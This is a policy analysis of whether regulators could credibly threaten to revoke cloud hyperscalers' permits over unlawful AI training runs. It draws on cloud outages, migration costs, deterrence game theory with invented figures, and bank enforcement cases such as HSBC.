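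Amazon first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. On 15 September, six months later, it announced that it could not recover customer data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network, and Amazon encourages customers to spread their systems over several zones in case one fails. In Bahrain the damage affected several zones, which was more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

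In a statement quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon said most customers had been able to restart in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. Geo News reports in *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) that the company had "exhausted every option" for data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time.

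Amazon's loss of its Bahrain region is probably the closest a hyperscaler has come to disappearing from a country, although Amazon plans to replace the damaged equipment. In one way it was worse than revocation, because a regulator would have no reason to destroy customers' data. But customers could move to Amazon's sites elsewhere and keep the same software, contracts and staff skills. Revocation by a large country would close all of Amazon's regions there at once, and customers whose data had to stay in the country would need a different provider.

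### How insurers model the loss of a top provider

Insurers worry about a long cloud outage because thousands of policyholders could claim at the same time. According to Lopez and Nkameni (2026), the European Union's insurance authority treats such an outage as a key scenario for testing whether insurers could survive a crisis. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, their paper, proposes a way to calibrate these tests.

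The best-known dollar estimates date from 2018, when Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* with the modelling firm AIR Worldwide. Their analysis of 12.4 million US organisations found that businesses could lose $15 billion if a leading provider went down for at least three days. Companies outside the Fortune 1000 would bear the larger share because they are more likely to use cloud providers. For an outage of three to six days, Insurance Journal (2018) gives the model's range of losses as $5.3 billion to $19 billion, of which insurers would pay between $1.1 billion and $3.5 billion.

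Guy Carpenter's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), which used a model the reinsurance broker developed with CyberCube, estimated that a long-lasting outage would cost the US insurance industry $14.3 billion, about four times the top of the insured range in the Lloyd's model. The gap shows how rough these figures are, though the two models may assume different lengths of outage and amounts of insurance. Both estimates are probably too low for today, because world spending on cloud infrastructure is now roughly ten times what it was in 2018.

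The October 2025 outage provides a rough check on the Lloyd's figure. Parametrix counted about ten critical hours, so its estimate works out at $50 million to $65 million an hour. Three days at that rate would cost around $4 billion. That is well below the Lloyd's figure, but the outage was only a partial failure of one Amazon region. The hourly cost would also change over three days. Some businesses can make up a lost morning's sales in the afternoon, but a small firm that cannot take payments for several days may run out of cash.

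### Why an outage is a poor guide to revocation

Multiplying an hourly outage loss by the length of a revocation would not give a meaningful estimate of what customers would lose. During an outage, most customers do best to wait, because the provider is working to restore the service and will probably succeed within hours. After a revocation, waiting would not help, so each customer would have to move, replace the service or do without it.

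With two or three years' notice, however, customers could copy their data and test a replacement while the old service was still running. Much of the loss would then be engineering bills and delayed projects, and relatively few payments or hospital appointments would fail. With two weeks' notice, many customers would face something like the Change Healthcare failure, and the old system would not come back. The harm from full revocation therefore depends heavily on how much notice the regulator gives, but longer notice also delays the penalty for the provider.

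Insurance would probably cover even less of a customer's losses than it does in an outage, because cyber policies commonly exclude losses from a government's seizure or shutdown of systems. Even a customer well insured against technical failure might have no cover if a regulator ordered the shutdown.

### Copying the data

A customer that leaves a cloud first has to get its data out. Suppose a hospital group stores 10 petabytes of scans and records and has a dedicated link to its new provider that carries 10 gigabits a second. Ten petabytes is 8 × 10^16 bits, so the copy would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, at full speed. Few links run at full speed for that long, and at 80% of full speed the copy would take 116 days. A link ten times as fast, also running at 80%, would cut that to about 12 days.

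Most customers have much less data than this, and could copy it in a few days if they were the only ones leaving. If the provider's permits were revoked, many thousands would be copying at once, through that provider's network to a few rivals. Each customer would also have to keep recording new data while the old data moved, and then check that the two copies matched.

Providers have traditionally charged customers egress fees for taking data out. The CMA found that these fees burden smaller customers most, along with those that store a lot of data relative to their total cloud spending. Amazon and Microsoft have since made voluntary commitments to the regulator on egress fees and on making their services work better with rivals' services, which the law firm Steptoe discusses in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. Under the new terms, UK customers can take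 their data out for free even if they are leaving only one service rather than the whole cloud, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

### Rewriting the software

Even if customers can copy their data to another provider for free, they may have to rewrite their software before it works there. A customer that runs common software on plain rented servers can often move it with modest changes. But a program written for Amazon's DynamoDB database sends requests in Amazon's format and relies on how that database behaves. To switch to a similar database from Microsoft or Google, programmers would have to rewrite the parts of the program that use DynamoDB and test it again. They would also have to rewrite and test the customer's rules about which employees and programs may read which files, because each provider has its own system of permissions.

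Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report*, from the UK communications regulator, describes the extra work customers face in reconfiguring their systems. The CMA adds that staff skills do not transfer easily between providers, and that delays in sending data between clouds discourage customers from splitting their work across providers. A company whose engineers have spent ten years with Amazon's tools would have to retrain them or hire others, and if permits were revoked, thousands of companies would be trying to hire the same people.

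Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, according to the CMA, so there is little evidence on how long a move takes. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, which gives them some experience with a second provider, but they usually spend most of their cloud budget with one. Small and medium-sized customers rarely use more than one provider.

A few companies have described how long their own moves took. Dropbox spent about two and a half years building its own storage system and moving most of its users' files off Amazon's, around 500 petabytes in all, and finished the bulk of this in 2015. The software company 37signals moved its applications off rented servers in about six months in 2023, but left its stored files with Amazon to move later. Netflix spent about seven years, until January 2016, moving from its own data centres to Amazon's cloud, and rebuilt most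 of its software as it did so.

These companies had skilled engineers and chose their own schedules. Netflix was in no hurry, so its seven-year move is weak evidence of how fast it could have left under an order. A hospital with a small technical staff might take longer than 37signals did, even to move a simpler system, particularly if it had to wait for its software suppliers to move first. Six months to a few years seems a reasonable range for a complicated organisation, but no one has tested that range with all of a hyperscaler's customers moving at once.

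### Finding room at rivals

If Amazon had to stop everywhere, customers would need to replace about $44 billion of cloud services a quarter, based on Synergy's figure for Amazon's market share. All the other providers together increased their quarterly revenue by about $47 billion over the past year, the fastest growth the market has seen. To absorb Amazon's customers, they would have to add roughly that much again, on top of what they were already building for their own. Revenue is an imperfect measure of capacity, because prices change and AI chips cost far more to rent than ordinary processors. An order from one country would affect only part of Amazon's business.

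Even so, rivals have little spare capacity. The newsletter article *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three of the largest providers were short of capacity in late October 2026. The shortage is probably most severe for AI chips, which a hospital's records system does not need. But data centres also compete for electricity, buildings and memory chips, so the shortage would still slow a rush of ordinary customers to rivals.

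After a revocation, the provider's machines would still work but would sit idle. For most customers, the quickest solution would be for someone else to take over those machines, since they would then not have to move their systems.

### What the EU Data Act changed

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch. Contracts cannot require more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete its part of the transfer, and must keep the service running and help the customer during that time. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months. Customers can also extend the transfer period, and they have at least 30 days after it ends to retrieve their data.

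From 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge for switching, including for moving data out. Until then they can charge only what the switch costs them. For basic infrastructure, the old provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new one. For platform services and finished software, it must offer open interfaces and export the data in a common machine-readable format. It does not have to rebuild the customer's programs at a competitor.

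The Data Act makes an orderly revocation easier, because customers have contractual rights to leave and a good idea of what help to expect. But its deadlines apply to the old provider's part of the switch and do not oblige a rival to have spare servers. A customer can take much longer to rewrite its software than the provider takes to hand over the files. Switching under the Act also depends on the old service running in the meantime, so if a regulator ordered the service to stop at once, the provider could not comply with the Act.

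### Nirvanix gives two weeks' notice

Nirvanix was an American company that stored files for businesses. In mid-September 2013 it told customers that it was closing and that they had until the end of the month to remove their data. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 October, and customers eventually got until 15 October.

A customer could have copied about 1.5 petabytes over a 10-gigabit link running at full speed for two weeks. A business with a few terabytes could move its data in time if Nirvanix's network could handle all its customers leaving at once, but one with several petabytes needed a faster link or the extension. Nirvanix suggested IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as alternatives and worked with IBM to help customers move.

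Nirvanix's customers mainly had to move stored files. A hyperscaler's customers would have much more software to rewrite, which would make moving harder. But Nirvanix had run out of money, whereas a hyperscaler that lost its permit could afford to keep its engineers and run the service for a long transition. UKCloud, a British provider to public bodies that went into liquidation in 2022, is a better guide to what a government can do when the provider is insolvent.

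### Megaupload's lawful users

The US government shut down the file-hosting site Megaupload on 19 January 2012 without warning its users. Prosecutors charged the company and its founder, Kim Dotcom, with large-scale criminal copyright infringement, seized its internet addresses and froze its money. Many people had used Megaupload to share pirated films and music, but others had stored their own work there.

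Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio, stored his videos on Megaupload and lost his own copies when a hard drive failed. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped him ask a federal court to get the files back. Prosecutors had copied some of the data as evidence and no longer wanted the servers, and they argued that the government was not responsible for returning users' files. Megaupload had rented the servers from Carpathia, which held about 25 petabytes of Megaupload's files and said that keeping the servers cost it $9,000 a day. Megaupload could not pay because its money was frozen. Goodwin's lawyers were still asking the court for a solution years later. In the Netherlands, another hosting company, LeaseWeb, erased 630 former Megaupload servers in 2013.

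The authorities shut down Megaupload even though it had 150 million registered users, according to prosecutors. Few of those users were organisations that a government could not do without, and many had used the site unlawfully, so the case does not suggest that the US government would treat a hyperscaler the same way. But it shows that lawful customers can lose their data even when nobody intends to destroy it, if no one has both the duty and the money to keep the servers running. A revocation order could address this by requiring the provider to pay for a period of continued access.

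Neither shutdown put much strain on the rest of the cloud industry. Nirvanix's customers could move to much larger companies with spare capacity, and Megaupload's users could sign up with another file host the same day. A hyperscaler's customers could not count on finding enough capacity elsewhere or on switching that quickly.

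## When a threat to revoke is believable

A regulator threatens to revoke a permit before anyone has broken the rules, but decides whether to carry out the threat after a violation, knowing how revocation would affect the hyperscaler's customers. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when a government has good reason to announce it but will not want to follow it later.

### A game in two steps

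A simple game captures the problem. The firm first decides whether to obey the rules. If it breaks them and the regulator finds out, the regulator then decides whether to revoke the permit or impose a fine. Solving the game means starting with the regulator's decision and working backwards, because the firm will try to predict that decision before making its own.

The regulator revokes only if the benefit, B, is greater than the third-party harm, C. B includes the further harm that revocation would prevent and the value of deterring other violations. B excludes damage already done, so if the developer has copies of a forbidden model elsewhere, most of B has to come from deterrence.

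The firm compares its gain from the violation, g, with the penalty it expects. Let p be the chance that the regulator detects the violation and q the chance that it then revokes the permit. L is the firm's loss from revocation, and F is the fine it would pay otherwise. The firm obeys only if

p(qL + (1 − q)F) > g

q measures the firm's belief about whether the regulator will revoke, because the firm has to guess how heavily the regulator weighs customers' losses and whether a court would block the order. If the firm knew B and C exactly, it would know what the regulator was going to do, and q would be either 0 or 1. A regulator that intends to revoke therefore won't deter the firm unless the firm believes it will.

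Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hyperscaler could gain $10 billion by hosting an unlawful training run. The regulator has a 50% chance of detecting the run, the fine is $3 billion, and full revocation would cost the hyperscaler $500 billion. If revocation would do so much damage that the regulator would never carry it out, the expected penalty is half the fine, or $1.5 billion, and the hyperscaler expects to gain $8.5 billion by breaking the law. But if the regulator has about a 3.4% chance of revoking the permit after detecting the run, the expected penalty reaches $10 billion. Above that chance, the hyperscaler obeys the law.

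A partial revocation that closed only the frontier-scale service might cost the same hyperscaler $60 billion. It would hurt far fewer outsiders, so the hyperscaler might see a 50% chance that the regulator would carry it out. The expected penalty is then 0.5 × (0.5 × $60 billion + 0.5 × $3 billion), or $15.75 billion, which is enough to deter. If the hyperscaler is sure that the regulator would never revoke in full, a penalty about an eighth the size of full revocation therefore deters better.

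These results depend heavily on the regulator's chance of catching the hyperscaler. The table shows the expected penalty for the same invented hyperscaler when that chance is 50% and when it is 10%. The hyperscaler obeys where the expected penalty is above $10 billion.

| If caught, the hyperscaler expects | 50% chance of detection | 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The $3 billion fine and no revocation | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
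| A 5% chance of full revocation, otherwise the fine | $13.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| A 20% chance of full revocation, otherwise the fine | $51.2 billion | $10.2 billion |
| A 50% chance of partial revocation, otherwise the fine | $15.75 billion | $3.15 billion |
| Certain partial revocation | $30 billion | $6 billion |

At a 10% chance of detection, partial revocation fails to deter even if it is certain to follow detection. A regulator that relies on partial revocation therefore needs good monitoring, but most of the evidence about a training run is in the operator's own records.

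### The limits of larger fines

In the invented example, a fine of more than $20 billion would deter the hyperscaler without any revocation, so legislators might prefer to raise the fine (F) instead. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) explains that large corporate fines often fail because a company cannot pay more than it has, a problem Coffee calls the deterrence trap. If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, and the authorities have an 8% chance of catching it, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company could pay.

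The trap is less of a problem for a company as large as Amazon, which could probably pay $20 billion and keep operating. But if the regulator had only a 2% chance of detecting the training run, the fine would have to be $500 billion, as much as the hypothetical hyperscaler would lose from full revocation.

Even when a company can pay a fine, other people bear much of the cost. As Coffee puts it, "When the corporation catches a cold, someone else sneezes." Shareholders lose money, as do bondholders and other creditors. A fine that threatens the company's finances may lead it to lay off workers who gained nothing from the crime. If it faces little competition, it may also recover the money by charging customers more. A hyperscaler whose customers cannot easily leave is well placed to do this, although higher prices would harm a hospital much less than losing its records system would.

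Coffee argues that judges understand this and hold back. In the price-fixing case against American makers of electrical equipment, General Electric paid the largest fine, $437,500, about 0.1% of its profit. A company can also rally politicians and unions by warning that a penalty will close local plants. In 1979, the Federal Trade Commission accepted an outcome it had obtained an injunction to prevent, mainly because a plant had closed and laid off 1,500 workers. A hyperscaler facing revocation could rally hospitals and government departments too.

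### Firms too big to jail

Coffee's trap limits a fine to what the company can pay. Werle (2019), in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, adds a lower, political limit, the largest fine the government dares to impose. In one example, a bank can make $500 million from an illegal service and has a 10% chance of being prosecuted. A $5 billion fine would remove the expected profit. But the bank's managers know that regulators think a fine of $2 billion or more could set off a financial crisis, so they expect to pay at most $2 billion. The expected fine is therefore at most $200 million, which leaves an expected profit of at least $300 million.

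Werle's full model also includes a manager. The government announces its enforcement policy, the firm offers the manager a wage and a share of revenue, and the manager then chooses how much lawful and unlawful work to do. Without the political limit, the government can sometimes deter crime by fining only the firm, because the fine gives the firm a reason to control its staff. With the limit, the firm may profit from the manager's crimes and has little reason to stop them.

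A firm in this position also has little reason to cooperate with investigators. Prosecutors usually reduce the fine of a firm that reports its own employees, but the reduction is worth less if the firm already expects a low fine, and reporting may reveal a crime the government would never have found. This is a serious problem for AI licensing schemes that use cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers. A hyperscaler that does not fear the penalty may also keep worse records, which lowers p as well as q.

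Werle wants prosecutors to charge the responsible managers, who could then be imprisoned or banned from the industry. Imprisoning an executive does not interrupt anyone's cloud service, so the regulator has much less harm to third parties to consider. But between 2001 and 2014, prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of the 306 cases in which they reached criminal settlements with companies. They also have to prove who knew what, which may be difficult if a customer's training run passed through several teams at the provider.

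The problem extends beyond banks. When prosecutors considered charging the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters, its lawyers argued that the four big accounting firms were "too few" for one of them to fail. There had been five until Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. The three largest hyperscalers could make the same argument.

### A small chance of a huge loss

There is a good case that a regulator does not need to make revocation likely. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that, under certain assumptions, a government can save money on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. The invented hyperscaler obeys if it sees at least a 4% chance of full revocation. Its directors cannot measure that chance precisely, and they may not want to risk the company on an estimate of 2% when the true figure could be 5%. On this view, evidence that a regulator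 would probably back down does not show that the threat would fail, because the chance of revocation could still be 4%.

Research on corporate behavior gives less support to this strategy. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that governments must reliably detect and punish most offenders to deter corporate crime. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* similarly argues that companies respond less to the threat of legal penalties than standard economic theory predicts.

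Coffee suggests some reasons why a threat to the company might not deter its managers. A cautious manager may fear a small chance of disaster, but one who likes risk may ignore it, and in some experiments business people made riskier decisions in small groups than alone. A manager's interests can also differ from the company's. Suppose a crime carries a 40% risk of detection, but a manager who obeys the law has a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target. The crime may then be a terrible risk for the company and still attract the manager. At a hyperscaler, a sales manager might worry more about losing a huge AI customer this quarter than about the company losing a permit in three years.

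The chance of revocation also tends to fall as the firm grows. If the invented hyperscaler doubled in size and L rose to $1 trillion, q would need to be only 1.7% to deter it. But the regulator would have more customers to worry about. If q fell from 5% to 1%, the expected penalty would drop from about $14 billion to $6.5 billion, and it would break the law. The hyperscaler could also lower q on purpose by signing up more hospitals and emergency services.

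B also matters here because it is larger for more dangerous violations. A regulator might accept enormous disruption to stop a hyperscaler from repeatedly hosting training runs that threatened many lives, but it would not do so over incomplete customer records. A large provider could therefore believe the threat for the worst offences and still feel safe committing lesser ones.

Announcing the threat can do harm before the regulator has proved anything. Coffee describes how lenders cut off credit to companies facing antitrust charges, so that even an innocent company may be unable to afford a long defence. After prosecutors charged the major forest product companies with fixing the price of corrugated containers, most of the defendants settled private lawsuits for an estimated total of $310 million. Two of the largest pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges and were acquitted. A formal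 warning to a hyperscaler could similarly lead customers to look for scarce capacity elsewhere, and some would not come back even if the regulator dropped the case.

A general threat, written into law long before any violation, might help in the same way. Customers who knew that a provider could lose its permit would have a reason to keep backups with a rival and avoid software that runs on only one cloud. That would reduce C, making the regulator more willing to revoke and the threat more believable.

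### Penalties that escalate to licence loss

An agency whose only sanction is revoking a licence is in a weak position. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation*, give the example of a regulator that can punish a television station only by putting it off the air. That is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, so the station can ignore the regulator over anything smaller.

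They propose an enforcement pyramid, with the mildest and most common measures at the bottom. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up if the firm does not comply:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. closure of a plant or temporary suspension of the licence
6. permanent revocation of the licence

The regulator follows a tit-for-tat strategy, cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, and forgiving it once it complies. This strategy does well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players gain from cooperating over many rounds but each can gain more in a single round by cheating. Ayres and Braithwaite think it also suits firms with mixed motives, because it does not insult managers who want to obey the law. They cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War. He estimated that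 20% of firms would comply with any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply if the threat to the evaders was credible.

Escalation also gives a hyperscaler's customers time to react. They can start to leave when they see the regulator moving up the pyramid, and C falls as they do. Meanwhile, the firm's continued defiance gives the regulator more reason to expect further violations, which raises B. Both changes make revocation more believable. A hyperscaler that would have dismissed a threat of immediate revocation might take the threat seriously after a fine and a suspension.

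Ayres and Braithwaite want the most severe penalty to exist because they think firms are more willing to negotiate when the regulator can impose harsher penalties. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group of agencies that had enormous powers, such as closing a life insurer or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". The pattern fits their theory, but it would look the same if the agencies were afraid to use their powers and the firms knew it.

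The pyramid has two weaknesses for AI permits. Ayres and Braithwaite say their example might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking, and hyperscalers resemble banks because many outsiders depend on them. Persuasion also works badly when a firm can gain everything it wants from a single violation. A training run may be over before the firm answers the regulator's warning letter. Starting at the bottom of the pyramid makes sense for poor record keeping, but for a dangerous training run the regulator would need to start higher, probably by suspending the service at the site.

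John Braithwaite's website lists later research in support of this approach, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found that a mix of measures probably works better than any one alone. This supports giving a regulator several penalties, but it offers little evidence about whether the heaviest would be credible against a firm as hard to replace as a hyperscaler.

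### Reputation and repeated play

A regulator that deals with the same firms for decades has more reason to revoke than one facing a single case. If it backs down, every other provider learns that it will probably back down again. If it revokes, the others should raise their estimates of q, and the value of their better behaviour counts towards B. A regulator might therefore accept harm to customers that would make no sense in a single case.

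This argument is weaker, however, when there are so few hyperscalers. If one lost its permit, many of its customers would move to the two or three others of similar size. The regulator would have shown its resolve, but revoking the next permit would harm even more customers, and the remaining hyperscalers would know this.

Revoking the permits of small operators would not help much either. A regulator that closed a company with one data centre and 40 customers would show only that it could bear a small C. A hyperscaler would learn more from seeing the regulator suspend part of another hyperscaler's service and keep it suspended despite complaints.

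Legislators could try to strengthen the threat by making revocation automatic. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat. But officials can avoid imposing a penalty they think excessive by not finding a violation. Where the law required prison for drunk drivers, many police officers declined to arrest them. In the invented example, automatic revocation fails to deter if p falls to 1%, because the expected penalty is then only $5 billion.

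### When several providers break the rules together

Revocation becomes even harder if several large providers commit the same violation. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2006) analyses a similar problem in banking. Healthy banks can buy one or two failed banks, but when many fail at once, too few healthy buyers remain, and the regulator's best option is to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks can foresee this, so they have a reason to make similar investments and fail together.

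Cloud providers could protect themselves from revocation by all adopting the same doubtful interpretation of a rule. If only one of them let AI developers split training runs to avoid a reporting threshold, the regulator could revoke its permit and its customers could move to the others. If the three largest all did so, customers would have almost nowhere to go. The providers would not need to conspire, since each could copy what its rivals were already doing without penalty.

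Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to behave alike, because a large bank may expect a rescue even if it fails alone. Small compute operators may be in a similar position. A regulator could close any one of them without much disruption, but perhaps not 30 of them in the same month. Designers of a licensing scheme could miss this if they focus only on the hyperscalers.

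Another paper on banks, *Let the Worst One Fail*, proposes a way to make the threat credible. The government helps the best-performing banks in a crisis and closes or merges the worst, so every bank wants to avoid coming last. The threat is credible because the government never has to close them all. A compute regulator could similarly suspend the frontier-scale service of whichever provider had the worst record and only fine the others. It would need a ranking that could survive a court challenge. The large providers might also find it easy to keep their records equally bad, since there are only three of them.

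### Who would decide

An international agency would probably have to leave the decision to revoke a permit to national governments. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits governments, but national authorities issue and withdraw airlines' operating certificates. An AI agency built the same way could inspect data centres and publish its findings, which would raise p, but q would still depend on the country that issued the permit.

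The company's home country has the most power over it, because that country can act against the parent company and its headquarters. For Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that country is the United States. But the home country also gets much of the tax revenue and many of the jobs, and it may regard the company as a strategic asset. If a training run mainly endangered people elsewhere, the home government could easily conclude that B was smaller than C.

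Home governments have often defended large companies against foreign penalties. British officials intervened for HSBC in its American money-laundering case. Werle reports that when American prosecutors pursued the French bank BNP Paribas for evading sanctions, the governor of the Bank of France joined BNP's chief executive in asking for leniency, and French ministers warned of damage to the economy. BNP still pleaded guilty and paid $8.9 billion. A senior European official also warned that a proposed $14 billion American fine on Deutsche Bank would threaten financial stability.

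In these cases the United States was punishing foreign banks, and it had unusual power over them because they needed access to dollars. The largest cloud companies, by contrast, are American, and few other governments control anything they need as badly as a global bank needs dollars.

The United States sometimes puts national security ahead of its cloud companies' business. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, for example, costs them some Chinese customers. A home government might well punish its own hyperscaler if it saw the violation as a danger to itself. The threat to revoke is least believable when the danger falls mainly on other countries.

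Those countries can revoke only local permits. Suppose a host country accounts for 5% of the hypothetical hyperscaler's business, so that losing its permit there would cost $25 billion. If the gain from the violation is still $10 billion and the chance of detection is still 50%, q has to exceed 77% for the threat to deter. The host country would have to be very likely to act, even though its own banks and hospitals would suffer. The hyperscaler could also move the unlawful training run to a data centre in another country, where the host has no authority.

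### Trade retaliation

A host country that punishes an American technology company may also face retaliation from Washington. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology. President Trump responded by threatening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among possible targets.

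The Commission fined Google again on 23 July 2026, this time €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest online platforms treat competitors. It objected to how Google ranked search results and to "anti-steering", which means stopping app developers from directing users to offers elsewhere (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). The US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*).

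Trump announced a trade investigation the next day. He promised the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff on the EU "at the earliest possible moment" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). A Google spokesman thanked the administration for its engagement.

The July fine was only about a quarter of one per cent of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and it did not stop anyone from using Google. If a penalty of that size can provoke a tariff threat within a day, a European order closing an American hyperscaler's data centres would probably provoke a much stronger response. The cost could fall on carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with cloud computing, and it would add to C. Heads of government and trade ministers would then want a say, even if the law gave the decision to an independent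 regulator.

But the Commission did fine Google in 2026, after more than a year of American threats. Retaliation makes penalties riskier for a host country without ruling them out, and the EU has shown it will accept some risk to enforce its laws. The evidence so far concerns only fines, which are far easier to defend politically than an order that would also disrupt European customers.

Host countries' threats would be more credible if they acted together. If a group of them accounted for 40% of the invented hyperscaler's business, losing all their permits would cost it $200 billion, and q would need to exceed only about 9%. It would also cost the United States more to put tariffs on the whole group than on one member. But any country could gain by staying out, since it would keep its cloud services and avoid the tariffs while the others carried out the threat.

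## Large banks that kept their charters, and small ones that did not

Banking has the longest record of governments deciding whether to revoke the licence of a lawbreaking company that many others depend on. Between 2012 and 2024, American authorities found that HSBC, Standard Chartered and TD Bank had broken sanctions or money-laundering law on a large scale. All three paid large penalties and kept their licences. Several smaller banks involved in similar scandals since 2016 have lost theirs or given them up.

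### When a US bank can lose its charter

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, charters and supervises US national banks. In 1992, Congress made money laundering a ground for losing a charter, a year after regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Rohit Chopra's draft *FDIC Enforcement Policy* traces the law to the BCCI scandal. The bank's customers allegedly included Saddam Hussein, the Panamanian dictator Manuel Noriega and the Medellín cartel.

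Under section 93(d) of title 12 of the U.S. Code (*Violation of provisions of chapter*), the Attorney General must notify the Comptroller when a court convicts a national bank under 18 U.S.C. 1956 or 1957, the main federal money-laundering offences. The Comptroller must then schedule a hearing and tell the bank that he intends to terminate its charter. He may take the same steps, but does not have to, if the conviction is under 31 U.S.C. 5322, which covers wilful breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act such as failing to run a proper anti-money-laundering programme, or 5324, which covers evading the duty to report large cash transactions.

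Even a conviction for money laundering itself therefore guarantees only a notice and a hearing. In deciding whether the bank should forfeit its charter, the Comptroller has to take five factors into account:

1. how far directors or senior executives knew of the offence or took part in it
2. how far the offence happened despite policies designed to prevent it
3. how fully the bank cooperated with law enforcement
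4. how far the bank has added controls since the offence
5. how far forfeiture would threaten the local community's interest in having adequate deposit and credit services

Only the fifth factor concerns harm to third parties, and it best fits a town that might lose its only bank. The factors do not include harm to the national financial system or foreign markets, although the section does not forbid the Comptroller from considering it. An official who feared that closing a global bank would cause a crisis might therefore prefer to prevent the hearing rather than raise that concern during it.

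Regulators had never used their power to revoke a bank's charter over money laundering in the 32 years to October 2024, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* (2024). Some banks pleaded guilty to other crimes, and others signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the bank keeps to the terms. Daniel Stipano, who spent 30 years at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told American Banker that a hearing for a bank "of any consequence" would be very disruptive, and could affect the wider economy if the bank was significant enough.

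Smaller American banks have also avoided losing their charters. Broadway National Bank, a small New York bank, pleaded guilty to Bank Secrecy Act crimes in 2002, paid $4 million and kept its charter. Riggs National Bank, which had taken more than $10 million in deposits from the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, pleaded guilty in 2005. By then PNC, a larger bank, had agreed to buy it, and section 93(d) does not apply to a buyer that acts in good faith.

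### HSBC and the Treasury emails

London-based HSBC has a US subsidiary with a national charter. From 2006 to 2010, the subsidiary had far too few compliance staff and gave Mexico its lowest rating for money-laundering risk. It failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the US subsidiary.

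HSBC had also broken US sanctions. From the mid-1990s to 2006 it sent about $660 million of prohibited payments through American banks for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Libya and Burma. Staff removed identifying details from payment messages, and some messages included notes such as "do not mention our name in NY".

In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.92 billion, roughly 9% of its pre-tax profit that year. It signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and accepted an outside monitor. HSBC admitted the facts but did not plead guilty, so there was no conviction to trigger section 93(d).

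Treasury emails that Congress obtained give an inside account of the deal. They appear in *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee. The staff were investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee did not officially adopt the report, so its conclusions need more caution than the emails do.

By early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. Its head, Jennifer Shasky, told other agencies on a conference call on 4 September that the department was considering one. A Treasury official called her announcement a "bombshell". Officials from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, were also on the call.

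Six days later George Osborne, the British chancellor, wrote to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and sent a copy to the US Treasury secretary. Osborne suggested that American authorities were demanding more from British banks than from comparable American ones. He also warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia.

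The agencies spoke again on 11 September. Shasky said senior officials were still "very strongly considering a prosecution" but wanted to understand the consequences first. OCC staff explained that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a charter hearing, and they could not rule one out. The FSA called HSBC the world's second most systemically important bank. According to a Treasury lawyer's email, it warned that merely threatening to revoke the charter might cause a global financial disaster. The FSA did not argue directly against prosecution but asked for urgent talks with senior Justice officials.

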